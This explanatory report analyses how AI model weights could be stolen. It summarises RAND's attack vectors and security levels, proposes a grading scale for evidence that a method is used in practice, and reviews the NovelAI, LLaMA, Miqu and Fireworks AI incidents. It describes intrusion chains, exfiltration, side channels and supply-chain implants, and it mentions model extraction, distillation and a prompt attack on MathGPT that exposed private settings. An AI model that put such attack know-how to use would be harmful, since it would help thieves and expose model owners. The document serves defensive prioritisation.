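# Evidence that methods for stealing AI model weights are used in practice, and how it should order defences

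## Model weights and the ways they could be stolen

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, converts a user's text into numbers, combines these with its weights through many billions of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into words. The weights contain almost all of the model's knowledge and abilities. They are stored as files, so anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the owner's help.

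Stolen weights are valuable because training a model is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, along with the work of gathering training data and devising the training method. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, equivalent to about 750 words). That price excludes the fixed cost of the specialised chips needed to hold a very large model in memory, but a company or a state can buy or rent those. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. It is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

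Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, compare stolen weights with stolen research ideas. A better training method helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to train with it, whereas a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests and close accounts, but it cannot supervise thieves who run the model on their own machines. They can also remove the model's safeguards with further training, as people already do with openly published models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, expect stolen weights to carry much the same risks as published ones, except that the most capable models are mostly unpublished. Nobody can recall a stolen model, or a published one that others have downloaded.

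### Where the copies sit

The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time, can take up terabytes. One terabyte is roughly the disk of a good laptop. RAND distinguishes five settings in which an owner has to protect them:

- the machines that train the model
- the research environment, where staff adjust and study it
- deployment for the company's own use
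- deployment to the public
- installations that another organisation runs on its own premises

Public deployment is hard to guard because the machines that answer customers must have the weights loaded and stay reachable at all hours.

Thieves can also target copies of the weights that nobody planned. Training software saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the half-trained weights. A researcher makes a temporary copy and forgets it, or a backup ends up in storage with weaker protection. RAND treats such extra copies as a separate danger because the security team may not know they exist. Hosting companies hold other copies. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that in October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a Californian company that trains and runs models for other businesses, and reached data that included unfinished weights belonging to a few customers.

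### One theft, step by step

An intruder with no connection to an AI company first needs a way in. Suppose they send an engineer a message that leads to a copy of the company's login page, and the engineer types in a password. The intruder now has a credential, which is any password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. A one-time code on the engineer's phone may not stop the intruder. RAND mentions a criminal service that gets past such codes for $400 a month. A physical security key would probably stop the attempt at this step.

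The engineer's account cannot read the weights, so the intruder looks for wider access. Perhaps someone left another key in a code repository, or an administrator holds emergency rights that bypass the normal controls. Strict limits on what each account may do would stop many intruders at this point. Those who get further reach the weights, on a storage system or a serving machine. Here the owner can require a second person's approval, or let staff use the model only through an interface that doesn't give them access to the file. The last step is exfiltration, which means moving the data out of the owner's systems. Alarms and caps on outgoing traffic can still catch the transfer, which takes time depending on the file size and line speed.

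The Fireworks break-in followed a shorter version of this pattern. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals first attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. A day later they used the provider to reach those machines, ran their own program there, and accessed customers' data.

The defender has several chances to stop an intruder on each path, but the intruder needs only one path that works. As an invented example, suppose each path has four steps, and the defences at each step stop half of all attempts. An intruder then gets through one time in sixteen. With ten such paths to try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (15/16)^10, or 48 per cent. If the owner improves every step on all ten paths to stop three attempts in four, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. But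 if there is also a forgotten backup behind a single barrier that stops half of all attempts, the total risk is still 52 per cent, nearly all of it from the backup.

The sum assumes that the steps are independent, which favours the defender because one stolen administrator's credential may get an intruder through three of the four steps. Dependence can also help the defender, since an intruder who sets off an alarm on one path puts the owner on guard along all the others. Even so, the main result fits RAND's advice that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in defences against another.

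### RAND's nine categories of attack

An attack vector is a distinct way for an attacker to get closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 in nine categories. It included most because it found a real attack of that kind, and a few based on what experts said. The examples below all come from RAND's study, and most don't involve AI.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The WannaCry malware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries |
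| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An intruder tricked his way into Uber in 2022 with messages aimed at staff |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | The SolarWinds hackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of internal data in 2023 through a token with too many permissions |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers recovered one layer of several OpenAI models by querying them as customers |
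| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Seventeen families of malware used USB devices to reach computers with no network connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Thieves posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Hackers entered the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for money |

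The first category of vectors includes zero-days, software flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker knows of them or has fixed them. The sixth includes side channels, the information that a machine unintentionally gives off through its power use, radio emissions, sound or timing. The AI-specific vectors include model extraction, which means working out weight values from a model's answers, and distillation, which means training a new model on those answers. Distillation copies a model's behaviour without obtaining its weights, but RAND counts it because the thief may end up with a model that is nearly as useful.

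The number of vectors in a category doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Physical access has seven partly because RAND lists an armed break-in and a military takeover separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real campaign typically chains together several vectors from different categories, as the imagined intruder did above.

### Classes of attacker and levels of protection

Few of these methods are available to every attacker. RAND therefore sorts attacking operations into five classes by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

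| Class | Typical attackers | People, time and budget | What the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: second login factor, regular software updates, access logs |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
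| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3: few people with access, copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading states | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even in use |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

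Insiders fit this scale badly. A disgruntled researcher has neither ten colleagues nor a million dollars, but already has access that a syndicate would have to break in to get. RAND puts insiders and syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. A company at SL2 may therefore have done everything right against outside hackers and still have little protection against its own staff.

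The definitions also become weaker at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives a more hopeful assessment of at least one part of the problem. It describes a heavily partitioned data centre for serving models, which operators could build now from proven technology. They would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would suit a defence ministry better than a company with millions of customers.

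### The question, and why other thefts count as evidence

RAND's experts also scored each vector, from 1 to 5, for how feasible it is for each class of attacker. They judged eight vectors probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. These scores are judgements about what an attacker could do to an average technology company. They don't show which methods attackers actually use, who uses them or how often. Someone with a limited budget needs that information to decide which defence to pay for first.

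Another approach is to ask experts directly for their priorities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society. The group ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states first in importance, hardware protection for weights in use fourth, and a tamper-resistant module to hold weights eighth. The ranking reflects what well-informed people fear, which may not match what thieves have done.

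The record of stolen or leaked weights contains too few cases to rank 38 attack vectors. Theft here means taking weights without permission to have them, while a leak means someone with permitted access passing them on. RAND knew of one leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably a second. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of theft up to December 2025, and the Fireworks break-in came ten months later.

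There is far more evidence about the theft of other valuable digital assets, such as source code, software signing keys and state secrets. This evidence is relevant to weights because the early steps of a theft, such as getting into a network with a stolen password, hardly depend on what the thief is after. Many of the victims were well defended. RAND's examples include Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies, so an AI company cannot assume that ordinary precautions would have kept the same attackers out.

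Other thefts are a weaker comparison towards the end of the attack chain, when the data has to be moved out. A signing key fits in a short message and a person can memorise a secret, but weights run to terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise notes that customer records are much smaller than weights and so easier to move out undetected. It also assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, whereas half of a company's source code or of a diplomatic archive can be very valuable. Weights can also be kept in a few guarded places, while source code tends to be on the laptops of everyone who works on it. For these reasons, the record of other thefts probably overstates how easily an attacker could move weights out.

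However, the weights of a commercial model must run constantly on machines that take requests from strangers, so their owner cannot lock them in a vault and take them out twice a year, as they could with a master key. An owner who discovers a theft also cannot cancel the weights and issue new ones, as they could with a stolen key.

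## How to grade evidence that a method is in use

Companies, journalists and researchers describe attacks in much the same words whether criminals carried them out or a university team tried them on its own equipment. Someone deciding what to defend against first has to tell these apart. An evidence grade from 1 to 5 records the difference:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone took model weights this way |
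| 2 | Someone breached an AI company this way, with no known loss of weights |
| 3 | It worked against other well-defended digital assets, such as source code or state secrets |
| 4 | Only researchers have shown that it works |
| 5 | People have only proposed it |

Grades apply to methods rather than incidents, and each method's grade comes from its best-confirmed case. If thieves used a stolen password and a forgotten backup to reach a weight file, both methods get grade 1.

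### From a report to a grade

Grading starts with naming the exact method. RAND, for example, lists digital access to air-gapped networks (networks with no connection to the internet) as a single attack vector. That vector includes malware families that crossed air gaps on USB devices, as well as experiments in which researchers sent data out of an isolated computer through its internal speaker or used a disk cable as a radio transmitter. The USB method deserves grade 3, and the other two deserve grade 4. A single grade for the whole vector would wrongly count the USB malware as evidence that the speaker and cable methods are in use.

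The next criterion is how far the attack got. An attacker may have tried and failed, got in without reaching anything valuable, or left with the weights. The fake cleaners at the London bank installed their keystroke recorders, but RAND describes the theft of hundreds of millions of pounds only as an attempt. Their case is good evidence that an intruder can get in by posing as a cleaner, but it doesn't show that the rest of the plan works. The grade for the Fireworks break-in depends on whether the criminals copied the unfinished weights they reached.

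The grade also depends on the asset attacked. RAND's example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data centre, where the attackers incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. They got past the physical security, but stealing a server doesn't necessarily give the thief its data, particularly if the owner encrypted the disks. The scale also has no grade between a laboratory result and use against a well-defended digital asset. One case that falls between the two is a series of burglaries in which a homemade device opened dozens of hotel rooms through a flaw in the locks. Methods like this stay at grade 4, with a note that criminals have used them on easier targets.

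Frequency is a separate judgement. A method is *isolated* if the public record has one case or one campaign, *repeated* if different attackers have used it or one attacker has used it on many victims, and *routine* if it is so common that people count cases instead of naming them. Weak passwords are routine, since they account for nearly half of all security incidents on customers' accounts, according to a Google Cloud report that RAND cites. The USB malware is repeated, since its many families span 15 years. These labels cover only public cases, and states hide their attacks better than criminals do.

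### Who says so

Sources differ in what they can know and in what they want others to believe. The table ranks six kinds of source from most to least reliable.

| Source | Why it helps | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Court record | Both sides can test the evidence | Courts see only the people whom police catch; an indictment is still just an accusation |
| Victim's disclosure | The victim has the logs | Companies play down losses and can report only what they detected |
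| Official advisory | Agencies see secret intelligence and many victims | Governments accuse rivals, keep quiet about their own operations and often withhold the evidence |
| Named reporting | Others can question the people quoted | People who can speak openly may know only part of the story |
| Anonymous reporting | It reaches people who cannot speak openly | Outsiders cannot tell whether several sources are repeating one rumour |
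| Security vendor | It often has the most technical detail | Vendors sell protection against the threats they describe and mostly see their own customers |

The order is only a default. A vendor's account moves up if outsiders can repeat the work. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw in graphics chips, and Trail of Bits, the security company that published it, released code that anyone can run. An official document moves down if its own source is weak. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* quotes a claim from the American intelligence agencies' internal wiki that French intelligence supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services and could read everything on them by 2004. The wiki attributed this to a cooperative source "with indirect access".

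A victim's admission also weighs more than a victim's denial, because the admission costs the victim something.

A case counts toward a method's grade if a court, the victim or a government with access to the evidence confirms it, or if outsiders can examine the malware or hardware. A case is disputed if it rests only on anonymous sources and the supposed victims deny it. Disputed cases should be noted beside the grade but should not raise it.

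### RAND's rule for listing a method

RAND applied a looser test to its 38 attack vectors, for a different purpose. It collected suggestions from the literature and from the experts it interviewed, then looked for a real attack of each kind. A method went on the list if it met any one of these conditions:

- RAND found evidence that someone had carried it out successfully against a real system
- most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely
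- several experts testified that real uses existed but were not public

The second condition let in several AI-specific methods, and the third let in a small number of advanced methods that states use. "Most of the experts who commented" may be a small group. When RAND later asked its experts to score the vectors, most gave feedback on only a minority of the vectors. Where RAND had no direct evidence of use, it offered similar or analogous examples.

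Listing proven and expected methods together is sensible for a checklist, since leaving out a method could cost a company far more than including an unnecessary one. It is less suited to deciding which defences to pay for first, because a method that has had victims for forty years gets the same single line as one that a few experts expect to see soon.

RAND also makes the stronger claim that the "vast majority" of the vectors "have been deployed in real-world environments". It describes its appendix as a collection of examples of attackers using the methods successfully against sensitive systems. The trade press repeated this without the qualifications. SecurityWeek reported that the study identifies almost forty vectors with examples of successful real-world attacks.

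### Checking the claim against RAND's own examples

The appendix gives at least one example for every vector, so readers can check the claim. The table below sorts the 38 vectors by the strongest example RAND gives for each.

| Strongest example | Vectors | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| A real attack | 28 | Nearly all the conventional hacking methods, all the supply-chain methods, most physical ones, bribery, planted employees |
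| An accusation, an unconfirmed report or an act under legal authority | 5 | Access to zero-days at scale, access to devices away from the office, extortion, leverage over an organisation, access that the organisation approves |
| Only flaws, tools or demonstrations | 5 | Existing flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that trigger code, model extraction, distillation, breaking open protected hardware |

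So 28 of the 38, or 74 per cent, are supported by a real attack. Including the middle group raises this to 87 per cent, which is fairly called a "vast majority", though the phrase slightly overstates the stricter count.

Many of the 28 methods have indisputably been used. Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, stole sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, and a London court convicted two of its hackers. The attackers who tampered with SolarWinds software reached Microsoft, Intel and the Pentagon. The evidence for the middle group is thinner than the headings suggest. For access that an organisation approves, RAND's only example is Carnivore, an internet wiretap that the FBI used with court permission. For extortion, it cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening their families, and reports of Chinese intimidation of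 exiles.

The AI-specific category has the weakest evidence. RAND's table gives a real attack for only one of its five vectors. In that attack, someone slipped a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. A second vector, existing flaws, has more support than the table shows, because RAND filed a relevant campaign under supply-chain compromise. In that campaign, attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many AI companies use, to reach sensitive data and steal computing power. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that real examples in this category were still scarce.

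#### A demonstration: LeftoverLocals

RAND lists LeftoverLocals as a flaw that lets a malicious program read private memory on a graphics chip, possibly including weights. The flaw is much less alarming for an owner of secret weights than that description suggests. Trail of Bits found that some chips from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD don't clear a small, fast area of memory after a program finishes with it. Another user of the same machine can then read whatever remains there with a program of fewer than ten lines.

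The team tried this on an AMD card while a second user chatted with a model of seven billion weights. Each time the model ran, the attacking program could recover around 80 megabytes of weights. That was enough to identify the model but far too little to rebuild it, since single layers ran to hundreds of megabytes. The team assumed that the attacker would then download the same model from a public website and reconstruct the chat by combining the model's last layer with the small amount of data left in memory. The attack therefore works only if the weights are already public.

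The researchers also replaced part of the chat software with their own version to keep the demonstration simple. Nvidia, whose chips fill most AI data centres, confirmed that its products were not affected. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* treats the flaw as a potential vulnerability of medium severity. LeftoverLocals gets grade 4 as a way to eavesdrop on chats, but barely gets it as a way to steal a full set of secret weights, because nobody has shown it doing so. However, Trail of Bits pointed out that a victim would have very few ways to notice the attack, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that it hasn't been used.

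#### A disputed story: badBIOS

RAND lists badBIOS among its examples of malware that communicates across air gaps. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported that something had infected his laboratory's computers over three years and was passing data between them by ultrasound, even with their network cards removed. RAND cites the first news story about this, from 31 October.

l33tdawg (2013), in *Researcher skepticism grows over badBIOS malware claims*, relayed an Ars Technica report that five days later other researchers still could not reproduce the findings. One of them, Arrigo Triulzi, had examined the forensic data Ruiu provided and was "getting increasingly skeptical due to the lack of evidence". Nobody has since proved that the malware existed.

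Other researchers later showed that sound can carry data between computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Research Shows Air-Gap Hopping Super Trojan BadBIOS Is Possible* notes that their technique gets data out of a machine that is already infected but does not help infect one. Ultrasound across an air gap is at grade 4 because of those experiments, and badBIOS adds no evidence. The other covert channels on RAND's list, such as turning a computer's memory into a Wi-Fi transmitter, are also laboratory work. RAND notes that data typically leaves isolated networks on USB drives.

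#### What the claim supports

Even after these corrections, RAND's claim supports the conclusion that most of the 38 methods have worked against a real target at least once. A company would therefore be wrong to dismiss bribery or tampered software updates as unrealistic. But neither the claim nor RAND's feasibility scores show whether anyone has used a method against an AI developer, or how often. RAND's experts disagreed even more about who uses the methods and how often than about whether the methods are feasible.

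### MITRE's maturity labels

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two catalogues that deal with the same problem in different ways. ATT&CK covers hacking in general. MITRE adds a technique to it only after someone has observed real adversaries using it, and turns away suggestions that are hypothetical or come only from a laboratory. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and such a strict rule would have kept out much of what researchers know about them. MITRE accepts laboratory results there, and since September 2025 it has labelled the techniques by the evidence behind them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels, which correspond only roughly to the five grades:

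| ATLAS label | What it requires | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | 4 |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise (a mock attack with permission) or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | 4 |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system | 1, 2 or 3 |

ATLAS's definitions divide grade 4 into feasible and demonstrated methods. LeftoverLocals would probably count as feasible, since the team set up both the victim and the attacker. The recovery of one layer from OpenAI's live models would count as demonstrated. An owner of weights has more reason to worry about demonstrated methods, because the researchers had to make them work on a real product.

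A technique counts as "realized" after a single incident in which a real attacker used it against an AI-enabled system, which can be a bank's chatbot as easily as a frontier model. The definition doesn't specify what the attacker took. This matters most for theft of AI intellectual property, which can mean taking training data or source code as well as weights. One confirmed theft of a small company's training data would meet the definition even if no frontier weights had ever left their owner's control. A grader therefore needs to look up the incident and find out which asset was lost before using the label to grade such a technique.

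Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS users can now filter techniques by maturity, to help them prioritise between emerging and mature threats. The filter would have been useful to RAND, which took three of its AI examples from ATLAS more than a year before the maturity labels existed. Two of these were the PyTorch attack and an attack on MathGPT, an application that turned users' questions into computer code. In the MathGPT attack, a carefully worded question gave access to the application's private settings.

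### A clear case and a doubtful one

Two stories about tampering with server hardware sound almost alike and end up with different grades.

The clear case is the interception of equipment on its way to a customer. A June 2010 article on an internal news site of the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes the method. Staff divert a shipment of servers or routers to a secret location, install a "beacon" implant that gives the agency a way in, repackage the equipment and send it on. The attacks succeeded. According to the article, they were among the most productive operations of the agency's hacking unit because they placed access points in "hard target networks around the world". The asset gained was access to those networks, and the article does not mention any specific data taken.

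The attacker, the NSA, described interception to its own staff in an internal newsletter that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. Staff might exaggerate their success in such a newsletter, but they had little reason to invent the practice, and NSA photographs show people carefully opening the parcels. A hard target is a well-defended one, so interception gets grade 3. Its frequency is rated "repeated" because this evidence covers only one agency, although interception may well have been routine for the NSA.

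The doubtful case is the Chinese supply-chain attacks on hardware that RAND says "allegedly" provide access to the servers of top American companies. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian company, giving them a way into more than 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The reported method is an implant at the factory rather than interception in transit, so the NSA article is not evidence for it. For the allegation, RAND cites The Intercept's article, which calls the Bloomberg story "highly disputed" and has much firmer evidence about American interception than about Chinese chips.

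Whether anyone carried out the factory attack is disputed. Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, six of them current or former senior national security officials. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and the American and British cybersecurity authorities saw no reason to doubt them. Two of the people Bloomberg named later said they were sceptical of its conclusions. Data Center Dynamics adds that the NSA called itself "befuddled". Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, found the attack plausible but didn't believe the report, because he thought someone would have published a photograph of a chip if they had been added to motherboards in bulk. Spies also have easier and less obvious ways into a network.

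The denials have weaknesses too. Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its motherboards, including the type in Bloomberg's article, and found nothing. But Supermicro paid for the tests, and a sample can miss a small batch meant for a few customers. American intelligence agencies admitted in 2009 that they lacked the technology to detect such tampering reliably, and that victims and investigators were unwilling to report it.

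Bloomberg returned to the story in 2021. Schneier, in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, summarises the new material, in which 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials described a long federal inquiry. They said the FBI began monitoring the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers around 2012. This makes it more likely that officials were worried about the company, but it doesn't establish that the malicious chips existed. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced, and Supermicro repeated that no customer or government agency had told it of a malicious chip.

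Under the rule for disputed cases, the Bloomberg story cannot raise factory implants to grade 3. They stay at grade 4 at best, with no frequency label, because there is no confirmed use to count. One implanted chip from a customer's server, confirmed by an independent laboratory, would be enough to change the grade.

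## Known cases in which model weights left their owners' control

Few cases of lost weights are publicly known. An intruder stole an image model from NovelAI in 2022. People with authorised access leaked Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In October 2026, criminals gained access to model weights at Fireworks AI and may have copied them. There have also been a few minor leaks, mostly of models whose owners were about to publish them.

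### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is an American subscription service that generates stories and anime-style images. On 6 October 2022, three days after it opened its image generator to subscribers, an intruder got into its code repositories and took the generator's weights and much of the source code. The files soon appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a download of more than 50 gigabytes, of which the main model made up only about 4 gigabytes.

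NovelAI announced the breach within days. It said someone had got into its account on GitHub, a site where companies store their code, and into other repositories. It didn't explain how. The intruder could have used a stolen password, a key left in the code or a software flaw. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

The company's announcement mentioned proprietary software and source code rather than weights, but outsiders could check whether the leaked weights were the company's. An image generator starts from random noise, which is set by a starting number. The same weights, starting number and settings will produce the same picture, and a different model would produce a different one. Users ran the leaked model with the settings of a picture that NovelAI's service had made of the anime character Asuka, and got a nearly identical picture.

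NovelAI could not get the model back. Within days, the most popular free program for running image models could load the stolen files. Hobbyists blended the weights into their own models, and many of the anime-style models shared over the following year descended from them. NovelAI stayed in business and trained better models.

The NovelAI theft is an isolated grade 1 case for the method of breaking into a company's repositories. The grade doesn't extend to stolen passwords or any other specific entry method, because how the thief got in is unknown. The case is also weaker evidence about frontier developers than its grade suggests. NovelAI was a small start-up that had built its generator by further training Stable Diffusion, a model anyone could already download. The thief gained the benefit of that extra training, which cost far less than training a leading model from scratch.

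### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Meta's researchers reported that the largest, with 65 billion weights, was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described. Meta sent the weights only to researchers who applied, gave their affiliation and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use.

About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan to download all four models, roughly 220 gigabytes in total, over BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to each other. Another user then proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page to save Meta bandwidth. The person who posted the models has never been publicly identified, but they either had Meta's approval to access the files or got them from someone who did, so no one had to break into Meta.

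Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its way of releasing the model. It sent takedown requests to some of the sites offering the files, but this did little to slow their spread. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of a leak. By July Meta had changed its policy and was letting almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

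The LLaMA case was a leak, not a theft, but it still puts the method at grade 1 because a recipient passed on weights that the owner had meant to restrict. It is stronger evidence about frontier developers than the NovelAI case because the largest LLaMA model was close to the best language models of its time.

Meta's problem was that it had sent out many copies of its weights, which better security on its own network would not have solved. Suppose a company sends its weights to 1,000 people, each with a one in a thousand chance of passing them on. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. With ten recipients, it's 1 per cent.

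### Miqu, January 2024

A Mistral model leaked even though the company had shared it with few recipients. On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. It had 70 billion weights and did surprisingly well on users' tests. People soon noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and gave answers much like those of Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as an online service.

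Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained on X that the source was "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. The copy was quantised, meaning that someone had rounded the weights to fewer digits to make the files smaller. The largest version was just under 50 gigabytes. Rounding reduces a model's quality somewhat, but users still found this one among the best they could run at home.

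Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise a copy. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to get the files removed, and they stayed online. Mensch instead suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

The evidence is good because Mistral confirmed that the weights leaked and how. Miqu is therefore a second grade 1 case of someone with permitted access passing on weights. It is probably also the second leak in RAND's count, which RAND treated as only arguable. That doubt makes sense because the leaked file was a degraded copy of an old model.

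### Leaks shortly before publication

The same thing has happened to models that were about to become public. In August 2022 the British company Stability AI gave researchers early access to Stable Diffusion, and someone posted a copy on 4chan before the official release later that month. In July 2023 the research version of its successor, SDXL 0.9, leaked in the same way a few weeks before Stability published the final one. The owners lost little beyond control over the release date. But these cases bring the total to four leaks from three companies, so passing on weights after permitted access counts as *repeated*.

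In July 2024, the day before Meta published Llama 3.1, someone posted what they said was its largest model, with 405 billion weights. The download was about 800 gigabytes, which is the right size for that many weights at two bytes each. It's not publicly known who posted it or how they got it, so the case can't support a grade for any method. It does suggest that a model's size alone protects it less than one might hope, at least when nobody is monitoring outgoing traffic.

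### Fireworks, October 2026

Fireworks suffered two breaches in October 2026, which are easy to confuse because the company described both in one update on 9 November.

The first case began when an outsider used Fireworks' own credentials. The company discovered this on 6 October. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which customers run to test their models. Some customers had stored keys and tokens for other systems in those settings. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials.

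At that point Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. It hired investigators from Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A month later, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the inquiry had found that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A company's early statement that it has found no evidence of access to models therefore deserves little weight while the investigation is still running.

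The second breach, on 24 October, came through the cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks said only that the program the intruder ran there led to "additional customer data impact". It's unclear whether any of the files were weights. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the breach the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

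Fireworks attributes the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. The victim pays for the computing while the criminals' customers use the models. Greig cites Google's investigators, who have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that the attribution is the company's own claim. Claims Journal adds that Fireworks tied the group to the first breach and did not say who was behind the second. If the attribution is right, the intruders were looking for keys they could sell and may have found the weights by accident.

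Three customers have described their losses:

- Uber said the intruder used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data, and David notes that Uber's alerts never went off. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, counts 7,870 people in the three states that gave figures.
- Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours.
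- Notion, which makes workplace software, said the exposed data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of its workspaces.

None of these is a loss of weights, so the customers whose models were affected remain unnamed.

#### Whether "incomplete models" were weights, and whether anyone copied them

The incomplete models that Fireworks described were almost certainly weights. Claims Journal and Bot Mutiny both give Fireworks' phrase as "incomplete models", while David writes "incomplete model weights". 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, and 杨 also mention weights, 杨 in a detailed list of the affected data, so the word "weights" probably came from Fireworks. In any case, a model on a training platform is little more than weight files and a few small settings files.

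The meaning of "incomplete" is less clear. 杨 and Stan take it to mean unfinished, like a training checkpoint, but 林's word could equally describe a set of files with parts missing. The difference matters because a thief could run a half-trained model, though it wouldn't work very well, but couldn't run one with missing layers.

The accounts also differ on whether the attackers copied the weights. Stan writes that the attackers "took" them, and Greig that they stole "AI-specific data". 林 says only that they gained unauthorised access. 杨 writes in a subheading that the weights leaked, but in the text below it that they were accessed. All these writers were working from the same company update, so counting how many report copying doesn't show whether it happened. Fireworks' own word was "impact", which could mean copying or only access.

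It seems more likely than not that the intruders copied the weights, since someone who can read a file can usually copy it, and they evidently used other things they found. But neither Fireworks nor a customer has confirmed this, so both methods, misused internal credentials and entry through a cloud provider, get grade 2. Confirmation that the intruders copied the weights in the first breach would raise the credential method to grade 1. Raising the provider method would require separate evidence that the files in the second breach included weights.

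Even then, the thief might gain little, because Fireworks mostly runs open models. Many of its customers' weights are probably adaptations of models that anyone can download, as NovelAI's were.

### Incidents that don't count as lost weights

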